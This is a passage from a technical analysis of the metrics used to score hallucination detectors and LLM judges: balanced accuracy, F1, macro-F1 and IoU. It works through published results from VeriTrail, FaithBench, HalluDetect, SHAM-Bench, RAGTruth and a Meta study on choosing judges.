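To check a claim, VeriTrail starts from the final text and works back towards the source. At each stage, a language model picks out sentences that bear on the claim and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "supported", the model next checks only the material that its evidence came from. If it is "not supported", the model next checks everything that fed into the texts it just examined, in case it overlooked something. VeriTrail ends the search and flags the claim after q "not supported" verdicts in a row, where q is an adjustable setting. It flags fewer claims with q = 3 than with q = 1 because each claim gets more chances to be cleared.

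| Claims | Setting | Unsupported flagged | Supported flagged | F1, unsupported | F1, supported | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | q = 1 | 83 of 96 | 105 of 609 | 58.5% | 89.5% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| Books | q = 3 | 68 of 96 | 22 of 609 | 73.1% | 95.9% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| News | q = 1 | 114 of 127 | 93 of 390 | 68.3% | 84.9% | 76.6% | 83.0% |
| News | q = 3 | 71 of 127 | 13 of 390 | 67.3% | 91.6% | 79.5% | 76.3% |

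On both sets, q = 1 has the higher balanced accuracy and q = 3 has the higher macro-F1.

Moving from q = 1 to q = 3 lowers balanced accuracy on both the news claims and the books, because the added misses outweigh the false flags removed. On the news claims, the move removes 80 false flags but also loses 43 correct ones. With 390 supported and 127 unsupported claims, missing one unsupported claim lowers balanced accuracy as much as 3.1 false flags do, so the 43 misses are equivalent to 132 false flags, far more than the 80 removed. On the books, the move removes 83 false flags and loses 15 correct ones. Each miss there counts as much as 6.3 false flags, so the 15 misses are equivalent to 95 false flags, only slightly more than the 83 removed.

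By the threshold rule from Lipton and colleagues, removing a flag raises F1 if its chance of being correct is less than half the current F1. For the book claims, 15 of the 98 removed flags (15%) were correct, which is below half of F1 (29%), so F1 rises by almost 15 points. For the news claims, 43 of the 123 removed flags (35%) were correct, which is slightly above half of F1 (34%), so F1 falls by a point. The higher macro-F1 of q = 3 on the news claims therefore comes entirely from the supported class, where fewer false flags raise F1 from 84.9% to 91.6%.

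Which setting is better depends on how the claims will be used. On the news set, 4% of the claims that VeriTrail passes with q = 1 are unsupported, compared with 13% with q = 3, so someone who publishes whatever passes would want q = 1. Someone who has to investigate every flag might want q = 3, because 85% of its flags are correct, compared with 55% for q = 1. Metropolitansky and Larson put the cost per news claim at $1.22 with q = 1 and $2.12 with the longer search at q = 3, compared with $2.41 for their human annotators.

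The disagreement between the metrics is not very stable. Metropolitansky and Larson also report both settings on a random subset of about a third of the claims, with only 31 unsupported book claims and 44 unsupported news claims. On that subset, q = 3 scores higher on both metrics for the books, and q = 1 scores higher on both for the news.

### How macro-F1 can reveal a one-sided checker

INFUSE's macro-F1 on the news claims is 30 points below its balanced accuracy. A gap like this can show that a checker nearly always gives the same answer, even if a paper reports no other numbers.

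Flagging at random always gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, but the macro-F1 depends on the share flagged:

| Share of items flagged at random | Macro-F1 at 24.6% prevalence | Macro-F1 at 67% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.0% | 24.8% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 32.8% |
| 30% | 49.8% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| 70% | 39.7% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 28.1% | 46.1% |
| 100% | 19.7% | 40.1% |

Macro-F1 falls as the share of outputs a checker flags moves away from the share that are actually unsupported. If a checker's balanced accuracy is close to 50% and its macro-F1 is well below that, the checker must be giving one label much too often.

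The size of the drop also shows which label the checker nearly always gives. A checker that always gives the same label has a macro-F1 below 33.3% only if that label is correct for less than half of the items. So a macro-F1 below 33.3%, with a balanced accuracy near 50%, means the checker nearly always gives the rarer label. INFUSE, for example, nearly always answers "unsupported" on a test set where only a quarter of the claims are unsupported.

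The test misses checkers that nearly always give the common label. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 25 of the 705 book claims, yet its macro-F1 (60.7%) is higher than its balanced accuracy (58.2%).

Macro-F1 can also fall well below balanced accuracy when a checker's answers aren't one-sided. VeriTrail with q = 1 has a macro-F1 of 74.0% and a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the books, although it flags a reasonable 27% of the claims. Its macro-F1 is lower because fewer than half of its flags are correct. The gap is therefore most informative about one-sided answers when balanced accuracy is near 50%, because the checker then has little skill that could also affect the gap.

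### FaithBench and True-NLI

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries meant to be hard for checkers. They chose articles from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard whose summaries five checkers disagreed on most often: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with a prompt. The final set has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models.

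Human annotators marked unsupported passages as "unwanted", "benign" if the information was true but missing from the article, or "questionable" if the case was unclear. For the two-label test, Bao and colleagues used the worst label any annotator gave each summary. They counted "unwanted" and "questionable" as unsupported, and "benign" as supported. About 67% of the summaries were unsupported by this rule.

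Bao and colleagues report that most checkers had an accuracy near 50%. In the 2024 version, the highest balanced accuracy was 58% and the highest macro-F1 was 55%. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) revised these figures to 62% and 57% in the conference version.

True-NLI, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, had a balanced accuracy of 50.6% and a macro-F1 of 28.2%. With 67% of the summaries unsupported, flagging everything gives a macro-F1 of 40.1% and flagging nothing gives 24.8%, so True-NLI must have passed nearly everything. A balanced accuracy of 50.6% means that recall is 1.2 points higher than the false positive rate, and only one pair of values with that difference gives a macro-F1 of 28.2%. Recall is about 3.5% and the false positive rate about 2.3%, so True-NLI flagged about 3% of the summaries.

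How FaithBench chose its articles probably explains some of the low balanced accuracies. If two checkers disagree about a summary, exactly one is right. On a test set consisting only of such summaries, their recalls would add to 100%, and so would their false positive rates. Their balanced accuracies would then also add to 100%, averaging 50% however good the checkers were on other summaries. FaithBench is less extreme because it selected whole articles and kept all ten summaries of each. Still, a score near 50% on FaithBench is weak evidence of how a checker would do on ordinary summaries, particularly for the checkers used in the selection.

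### Newer results on FaithBench

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested more checkers on FaithBench with a different labelling rule. They gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, then dropped the "benign" and "questionable" summaries. This left 396 unsupported and 203 supported summaries, a prevalence of 66.1%. The values in the last column below are estimated in the same way as for True-NLI, except for FaithJudge, whose counts Tamber and colleagues published.

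| Checker | What it judges | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | Whole summary | 50.3% | 26.1% | about 1% |
| AlignScore-large | One claim at a time | 62.8% | 59.6% | about 46% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 52.6% | 32.9% | about 6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | One claim at a time | 66.7% | 63.7% | about 48% |
| o3-mini-high | Whole summary | 68.8% | 60.7% | about 31% |
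| FaithJudge with o3-mini-high | Whole summary, with nine labelled examples | 84.0% | 82.1% | 58% |

AlignScore-large and HHEM-2.1-Open pass nearly every summary when they judge it as a whole. When a language model first splits the summary into claims, both flag about half. This is probably because one wrong detail has little effect on the score of a long, mostly accurate summary but dominates the score of a single claim. Judging claims separately also gives a checker more chances to flag something, which would raise the flag rate even if its judgments were no better. But balanced accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, so the extra flags went mostly to unsupported summaries.

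Among the checkers that Tamber and colleagues tested without giving them labelled examples, o3-mini-high has the highest balanced accuracy, and HHEM-2.1-Open, run on separate claims, has the highest macro-F1. By the same estimate, o3-mini-high found about 44% of the unsupported summaries and wrongly flagged 6% of the supported ones, while HHEM-2.1-Open found about 60% and wrongly flagged 26%. Here the checker with the higher macro-F1 flags more, whereas the VeriTrail setting with the higher macro-F1 flags less. In all three comparisons, the option with the higher macro-F1 has a flag rate closer to the prevalence of unsupported outputs.

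FaithJudge is much better than the others, but it also uses more information. For each summary, it shows a language model the other nine summaries of the same article with their human annotations. It can therefore judge a new model's summary of one of these 75 articles, but not a summary of an article that has no annotated summaries. With o3-mini-high as the judge, it flagged 322 of the 396 unsupported summaries and 27 of the 203 supported ones.

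Leaving out the "questionable" and "benign" summaries raised FaithJudge's balanced accuracy. It flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. If questionable summaries count as unsupported and benign ones as supported, as in the original FaithBench test, its balanced accuracy falls from 84.0% to 78.2%, so scores from the two versions of the test are not directly comparable.

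### A legal chatbot and a missing prevalence

The last case comes with precision and recall but no prevalence. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built a checker for a chatbot that helps consumers in India with legal complaints. They tested it on 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts, alongside two existing checkers:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
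| HHEM-2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

A recall of 98% with a precision of 28% could come from flagging nearly every turn, if slightly more than a quarter of the chatbot's turns were unsupported, or from a fairly good checker, if far fewer were. Anaokar and colleagues don't report the share of unsupported turns, but their figures limit what it could be.

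The formula used for ReaLMistake gives the false positive rate from recall t, precision p and prevalence π: f = t × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p. Since f can't be more than 100%, π/(1 − π) can't be more than p/(t(1 − p)). For HHEM-2.1 that is 0.279/(0.984 × 0.721), or 0.39, so prevalence is at most about 28.2%. Below that limit, very different checkers would fit the published figures:

| Assumed prevalence | Always flag: F1 | HHEM-2.1: F1 | HHEM-2.1: false positive rate | HHEM-2.1: balanced accuracy | LettuceDetect: balanced accuracy |
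|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 43.5% | 28% | 85% | 86% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 43.5% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 85% | 57% | 62% |
| 28% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

Always flagging has a higher F1 than HHEM-2.1 only if prevalence is between about 27.8% and 28.2%. HHEM-2.1 therefore probably has the higher F1, but its lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points. Anaokar and colleagues could have settled this by including a row for always flagging, because its precision equals the prevalence.

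One other figure suggests that prevalence is near the top of the range. The conversations average 7.39 turns and 4.04 detected hallucinations, and about 55% of HalluDetect's detections are correct. If the 4.04 are its raw detections, about 2.2 per conversation are real, which is enough to affect 30% of the turns, or fewer if some turns contain several. At a prevalence in the high twenties, HHEM-2.1 would have flagged nearly every turn. The prevalence estimate is rough because it ignores hallucinations that HalluDetect missed and because annotators may already have removed the false detections. If all 4.04 were real and each was in a different turn, 55% of turns would be unsupported, which is above the limit.

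The limit of 28.2% is also approximate, because Anaokar and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each conversation and averaged them, and the printed F1 scores are the harmonic means of those averages. A few conversations with unusually many or few hallucinations could shift the limit by some points.

HalluDetect's F1 scores of 65.1% and 68.9% are far above that of always flagging, which can't exceed about 44% at any prevalence within the limit. HalluDetect flags sentences, while the other two checkers label whole turns, but unsupported sentences should be rarer than turns that contain one, which would lower the F1 of always flagging further. A more serious concern is that the annotators used HalluDetect's output when they labelled the conversations. They may have overlooked errors that it did not flag, which would inflate its recall.

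The low precision of HHEM-2.1 and LettuceDetect may partly reflect a different definition of "unsupported". Both compare a reply with the retrieved documents, but a chatbot's reply also contains polite offers, questions to the user and common-sense remarks, which don't appear in legal documents. In one example, LettuceDetect flagged a clarifying question. HalluDetect rates the severity of each suspected error from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4, so it still reports an invented phone number but ignores "feel free to ask". The human labels apply a similar standard. If anything missing from the source counted as unsupported, some of the two checkers' false flags would be correct.

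HHEM-2.1 seems to be the same model as the HHEM-2.1-Open that Tamber and colleagues tested. It flagged about 6% of FaithBench's whole summaries, although two-thirds were unsupported. On the legal conversations, it probably flagged most items, when at most about 28% were unsupported. Its threshold would have to move in opposite directions to suit the two test sets.

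## SHAM-Bench: F1 and balanced accuracy when unsupported words are rare

The checkers discussed so far mostly give one verdict on each claim, sentence or response. Others mark the exact words that lack support, so that a user can fix a wrong date without rereading the whole answer. Even a faulty response usually consists mainly of supported words, so unsupported words, the positive class, are often very rare. The case for using F1 rather than balanced accuracy is strongest for this word-level detection.

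### What SHAM-Bench measures

SHAM-Bench, which Huang and Lane introduced in October 2026, combines 6,461 responses from six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A word counts as unsupported if it overlaps a marked passage, and as flagged if it overlaps a checker's marking. The main score is F1 over words, calculated for each response and then averaged.

The table gives the average share of unsupported words per response and the F1 of three checkers. PsiloQA is a small model trained on machine-labelled answers. The RAGTruth detector is a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data. GPT-5-mini is a general-purpose model that received a prompt and reasoned before answering.

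| Responses | Dataset | Unsupported words | PsiloQA | RAGTruth detector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | RAGTruth | 3.0% | 5.3% | 83.5% | 54.1% |
| Business descriptions | RAGTruth | 4.0% | 8.9% | 65.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers from retrieved passages | RAGTruth | 4.1% | 7.2% | 86.5% | 60.3% |
| Translations | Zhou | 13.6% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 43.5% |
| Answers to open questions | FAVABench | 14.2% | 21.0% | 32.7% | 26.0% |
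| Summaries | FaithBench | 15.4% | 22.5% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Biographies | HalluEntity | 22.7% | 36.3% | 35.4% | 52.5% |
| Answers to open questions | Mu-SHROOM | 32.6% | 55.6% | 43.5% | 64.2% |
| Summaries by older models | Zhou | 46.6% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 51.4% |

Averaged over the six tasks, the RAGTruth detector scores highest at 51.8%, followed by GPT-5-mini at 49.8%. The detector's lead comes from the three sets that resemble its training data. GPT-5-mini is more consistent across tasks. Without reasoning, its average drops to 42.5%.

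PsiloQA's F1 mostly follows the share of unsupported words. Flagging every word would give an F1 of at most 5.8% on the RAGTruth summaries and 37.0% on the biographies, close to PsiloQA's 5.3% and 36.3%. On the biographies, PsiloQA flagged 99% of the unsupported words with a precision of 24%. Huang and Lane attribute this over-flagging to its training data, in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations.

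Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about where a passage begins and ends. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. In one translation, it flagged 24 words where people had marked two, with one word in common, for an F1 of 7.7%. GPT-5.4 reviewed the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely and attributed 64% of these misses to faulty human labels, but nobody checked its judgments by hand.

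### The case for F1

Suppose 1% of words are unsupported, and a checker flags 90% of those and 10% of the supported words. Its balanced accuracy is 90%. In 10,000 words, it flags 90 of the 100 unsupported words and 990 of the 9,900 supported ones. Only 8.3% of its flags are correct, and F1 is 15.3%. In a 200-word response with two unsupported words, it would also flag about 20 supported words.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a large difference in false flags between two checkers, as in the earlier comparison with macro-F1, and this happened with real checkers on RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo and their own fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to mark the unsupported text in the same test responses, then calculated precision and recall over characters. The last two columns below are estimated by assuming that 4.1% of characters are unsupported, which is the share of unsupported words implied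 by SHAM-Bench's counts for these responses.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 60.9% | 18.4% | 28.3% | about 11% | about 75% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 50.2% | 55.6% | 52.7% | about 2% | about 74% |

GPT-4-turbo and the fine-tuned model are practically tied on balanced accuracy. But more than four-fifths of the text that GPT-4-turbo flagged was supported, compared with less than half for the fine-tuned model. Anyone using the flags to edit responses would probably prefer the fine-tuned model, even though it finds somewhat less of the unsupported text.

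F1 separates them because it doesn't count true negatives, which here are the supported words that the checker doesn't flag. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, consider this appropriate when true negatives are uninteresting or practically unlimited, but less so in medical diagnosis, where correctly identifying healthy people can also matter.

Supported words in a response are mostly uninteresting in this sense. Passing a supported sentence is useful to the reader, but having twenty words doesn't make it twenty times as useful. Most of those words, such as "the" and "of", were unlikely to be flagged on their own.

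The number of true negatives also depends on how long the text is. If a 100-word response has 10 unsupported words, and a checker flags 8 of them along with 45 of the 90 supported words, its balanced accuracy is 65% and its F1 is 25.4%. If the model had added 900 words of supported text and the checker had passed all of it, balanced accuracy would rise to 87.7%, but F1 would still be 25.4% because the checker would have flagged the same words.

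Huang and Lane chose F1 because earlier work on marking unsupported passages used it and because the majority class doesn't dominate it. They consider balanced accuracy and macro-F1 less suitable because both give weight to the supported class, whereas SHAM-Bench is meant to measure how well checkers find unsupported words. They didn't use areas under curves because these need a score for each word, and several of the checkers return only marked passages.

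The majority-class argument applies to plain accuracy but not to balanced accuracy. The better argument against balanced accuracy concerns precision.

Plain accuracy can be very misleading when unsupported words are rare. In the thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) trained classifiers to find planted errors in answers to science questions, using a language model's internal signals. Only 4.4% of the test tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to an error, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 95.6% accurate. Eighteen classifiers reached an accuracy of 95% to 96%, but their average F1 was 3%, and for ten of them it rounded to zero.

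Preiß then added a component that chooses the labels of neighbouring tokens together, and average F1 rose to 22% while accuracy stayed at 95% to 96%. Balanced accuracy would also have shown that the original eighteen classifiers performed poorly, because none had a recall above 9% and so none could have scored above about 55%. F1 adds the most information beyond balanced accuracy when a checker finds many of the unsupported words but also flags many supported ones.

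### Intersection-over-union

Some evaluations of marked text use intersection-over-union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, instead of F1. It divides the number of words that are both flagged and unsupported by the number that are either:

- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU does, so the two always rank checkers the same way if both use the same counts. Hand and colleagues recommend the IoU form because it is easier to interpret. It is the share of all unsupported or flagged words that are both. In the example with 1% unsupported words, IoU is 90/1,090, or 8.3%.

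*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition that covered 14 languages and used IoU over characters. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports that a 2026 successor for models that answer questions about images still ranks systems by IoU, along with two measures of how well their probabilities match the annotators'.

If a response contains unsupported text, marking every character gives an IoU equal to the unsupported share, because the union is then the whole response. The Mu-SHROOM organizers included marking everything and marking nothing as baselines, according to *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The system in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) beat the mark-everything baseline in every language except Chinese, where the baseline scored slightly higher.

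F1 and IoU can rank checkers differently when scores are averaged over responses. Suppose two responses have 10 unsupported words each. Checker A flags all 10 in one response and none in the other, while checker B flags 4 in each. Neither checker flags any supported words.

| Checker | Mean IoU | Mean F1 | Pooled IoU | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 10 in one response, none in the other | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
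| B: 4 in each response | 40.0% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

A has the higher mean IoU, and B has the higher mean F1. Converting IoU to F1 raises intermediate values but leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, so averaging F1 scores favors consistent partial success. If we pool the counts from both responses before calculating the metrics, A scores higher on both.

Huang and Lane say only that they expect F1 and IoU to produce similar rankings, which is reasonable for SHAM-Bench's averaged scores. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) treats maximizing expected F1 and maximizing expected IoU as separate problems, and proves a limit on how much expected IoU a system can lose by maximizing expected F1 instead.

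### Responses with no unsupported words

Averaging over responses creates a bigger problem when a response has no unsupported words, because true positives and false negatives are then both zero. F1 is zero if the checker flags even one word and undefined (0/0) if it flags nothing. IoU has the same problem. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which describes another Mu-SHROOM system, sets IoU to 100% when neither the annotators nor the checker marked anything.

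The SHAM-Bench paper doesn't give a rule for undefined F1, but one of its results implies the same choice. On responses without marked passages, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged an F1 of 13% without reasoning and 67% with it. F1 on such a response is zero if the model flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. If undefined F1 is counted as 100%, Qwen3-4B left 13% of these responses unflagged without reasoning and 67% with it.

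This rule makes sense for a single clean response, where flagging nothing is correct. But it gives a checker that never flags anything an average F1 equal to the share of clean responses, while its pooled F1 is zero.

That share is large in parts of RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues' recalls, for each task and overall, imply that about 64% of the business descriptions in the test set contain something unsupported, compared with 23% of the news summaries and 18% of the answers. The first row below uses these estimates, and the other rows are from SHAM-Bench:

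| Checker | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag (estimated) | about 82% | about 36% | about 77% |
| RAGTruth detector | 86.5% | 65.4% | 83.5% |
| LettuceDetect | 83.3% | 61.4% | 69.5% |
| FAVA | 69.5% | 24.3% | 76.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, optimized prompt | 79.0% | 36.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 60.3% | 52.8% | 54.1% |

Only the RAGTruth detector clearly beats never flagging on all three tasks. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, averages 36% for precision, recall and F1 on the business descriptions, whether SHAM-Bench counts words or sentences. A checker that flags nothing would score almost exactly the same, so Olmo-3-7B-Think probably flagged very little. GPT-5-mini scores far below never flagging on the answers and summaries. It may still be more useful, because one wrongly flagged word in a clean response lowers that response's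 F1 from 100% to zero.

The averaging method also explains much of the difference between two published scores. The RAGTruth detector has an average F1 of 83.5% on news summaries in SHAM-Bench. Niu and colleagues instead pooled the characters of all the summaries, and their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 38.8%. Pooling needs no rule for scoring clean responses, but it gives long responses more weight.

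### Counting responses instead of words

Many studies that use RAGTruth count whole responses instead of words. For example, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calculates all its metrics this way. The same checker can get very different scores depending on which unit is counted.

On the business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had 100% recall, 64.3% precision and an F1 of 78.3% at the level of whole responses. Flagging every description would give the same scores, since about 64% of them are faulty, so its balanced accuracy was about 50%. Three other checkers had lower F1 scores than always flagging, from 72.1% to 77.4%. Only the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B did better, with 88.1%.

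Measured over characters, GPT-4-turbo's F1 on the same descriptions was only 28.2%, but the model did better than chance. Its precision was 17.9%, more than four times the share of unsupported text, and it found 66.4% of that text. Its balanced accuracy over characters was about 77%. The model located errors fairly well, but it flagged something in practically every description, so its classifications of whole descriptions were worthless.

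*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports results that allow the same comparison for claims. In the first of its system's two stages, a detector judges whole responses. On RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, the detector correctly flagged 740, wrongly flagged 176, missed 203 faulty ones and correctly passed 1,581. Its F1 was 79.6% and its balanced accuracy was 84.2%.

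A second model, the verifier, then checks each claim in the 916 flagged responses, and the system deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 of the 7,926 claims to the human annotations, and 1,206 of those overlapped a marked passage. The first row below covers these claims. The second covers responses, where a response counts as flagged if the system changed at least one claim in it.

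| Unit | Unsupported | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Always flag: F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 17.4% | 85.8% | 27.1% | 40.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% | 79.4% |
| Responses | 80.8% | 98.1% | 83.5% | 83.2% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 57.3% |

Scoring whole responses instead of individual claims raises F1 by 35 points and lowers balanced accuracy by 22. The high F1 on responses means little, since a system that edited every response would have an F1 of 89.4%. Responses average almost nine claims each, so a false positive rate of 27% per claim would put at least one false flag in most clean responses. The system edited 83.5% of the responses that annotators marked as clean.

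The balanced accuracy of 79.4% on claims doesn't show that three in five flags were wrong. It also helps little in choosing a threshold. Moving the verifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would remove 451 false flags and lose 83 correct ones. Balanced accuracy would rise by only half a point, to 79.9%, while F1 would rise from 54.6% to 58.5%.

A checker that gives every sentence the same label can also get a high sentence-level F1. On SHAM-Bench's summaries by older models, PsiloQA has the highest sentence-level F1 of any checker, 90.6%. These summaries average about 20 words, so most are probably a single sentence, and 91% of them contain something unsupported. Flagging every sentence would therefore score about 91%.

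## A Meta study: choosing an LLM judge by balanced accuracy

A developer comparing two models often needs to know only which one makes errors more often, and may never look at individual flags, whereas someone editing a response needs to know which words are wrong. In *Balanced Accuracy*, written in December 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, Collot and five colleagues at Meta argue that balanced accuracy is the right metric for choosing a checker to compare models.

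Collot and colleagues call the checker a judge. Their positive class is any behavior the developer wants to count, such as a violation of safety rules. They test judges on a "golden set" of human-labeled responses, then use the chosen judge to measure violation rates on new responses. Golden sets are usually imbalanced because violations are rare and labels are expensive.

### How a judge shrinks differences

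Suppose a model's true violation rate is π. A judge with recall t and false positive rate f will report the flag rate

q = πt + (1 − π)f = f + (t − f)π.

If the same judge measures two models with true rates π₁ and π₂, the f at the front cancels:

**q₁ − q₂ = (t − f)(π₁ − π₂).**

The judge therefore multiplies every true difference by t − f, which is Youden's J. With t = 80% and f = 20%, models with true rates of 5% and 15% get measured rates of 23% and 29%, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. A judge that gives every response the same label has a J of zero and measures no difference between models. Since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves differences best.

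Solving the first equation for π gives a correction for a single measured rate:

**π = (q − f)/(t − f).**

For the first model above, (23% − 20%)/60% gives 5%, the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below f/(f + 1 − t) and too low when it is above. Here the threshold is 50%, so this judge's uncorrected rate is too high for any model that breaks the rules less than half the time.

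### Sixteen more violations, 64 more false alarms

The first of the paper's two real cases compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. The data are proprietary, but the paper gives the counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 32.1% | 40.5% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 47.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 68.1% | 70.7% |
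| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge and say that the other three summary metrics would have picked the wrong one.

A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so B scores higher. By the rule from Lipton and colleagues, extra flags raise F1 only if the share of them that are correct exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is 23.6% here, and only 16 of A's 80 extra flags (20%) are correct, so B's F1 is slightly higher. Balanced accuracy weighs one miss as much as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms, so A scores much higher.

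### What a miss has to cost

Someone who acts on the flags can replace these built-in prices with real ones. Ignoring any benefit from correct verdicts, the expected cost per response is

**π(1 − t) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)f × cost of a false alarm.**

If a miss costs 1/π and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − π), the expected cost is (1 − t) + f, or 1 − J. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy therefore minimizes expected cost when a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) makes this point about medical tests. Smits shows that J treats the two errors as equally undesirable only at a prevalence of 50%, which corrects Youden's own description of the index as treating them equally.

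The next table gives the total cost of each judge's errors on the 1,000 responses, in units of one false alarm:

| Cost of one miss | Judge A | Judge B | Never flag | Always flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | 83 | 917 |
| 3 | 193 | 177 | 249 | 917 |
| 11.05 (balanced accuracy's price) | 354 | 467 | 917 | 917 |
| 50 | 1,133 | 1,869 | 4,150 | 917 |

The best option differs in each row. Never flagging is best if a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, B is best from there to 4 times, A from 4 to about 39, and flagging everything above that. Balanced accuracy weights misses relative to false alarms so that never flagging and flagging everything score the same.

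The weight that balanced accuracy gives a miss relative to a false alarm changes with prevalence, although the harm each does to the user may not. If t and f stay the same, A has the higher balanced accuracy at any prevalence. But if only 1% of responses were violations, A would be the better choice only if one miss were worse than about 36 false alarms. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men. He objects to using the index by default, but accepts that giving misses a high weight makes sense in screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor.

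Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the judge with the higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false alarms, and that a safety team may care most about recall. They recommend looking at the confusion matrix as well. They also warn that with more than two labels, balanced accuracy gives a rare, badly labelled class as much weight as any other.

### Noise matters as well as shrinkage

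These consequences matter less to a developer who only wants to rank models, but J isn't quite the right criterion for ranking either. If t and f are the same for two models, any judge with a positive J would rank them correctly given unlimited responses, because shrinking the difference between them doesn't change its direction. With a limited number of responses, random variation could hide the shrunken difference.

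A flag rate q measured on n responses has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which shrinks as q approaches zero. A judge that rarely flags anything therefore has less noise, but often a smaller J too. How well it separates two similar models depends on J/√(q(1 − q)), which ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation coefficient at any given prevalence.

In the first case, A's J is 25% higher than B's, but A's value on this combined measure is only about 1% higher at the golden set's prevalence. Below a violation rate of about 7%, B does better. The paper's second case goes further. Its golden set has 200 violations among 1,000 responses. One judge catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and the other catches 40 with none. The first has the higher balanced accuracy (61.3% against 60.0%), and Collot and colleagues prefer it. The table shows how many responses from each model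 a developer would need for the expected difference to be two standard errors:

| Judges | True rates of the two models | Judge A needs | Judge B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 2% and 4% | about 7,250 | about 6,790 |
| First case | 10% and 20% | about 380 | about 420 |
| Second case | 15% and 25% | about 1,030 | about 770 |

In the second case, the judge with the lower balanced accuracy needs a quarter fewer responses. Choosing by accuracy, which the paper criticizes for selecting the wrong judge there, gives the judge that separates these models better. The gap of 2.5 points in J is within sampling error, so the golden set is too small to show which judge is better. A perfect judge would need only about 580 responses to separate the models in the first row, far fewer than either judge needs in that case.

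### The simulation

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose t and f were random numbers between 0 and 1. Every judge measured every model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then checked which judge they would have selected using each metric on a simulated golden set.

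| Metric | Selected the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

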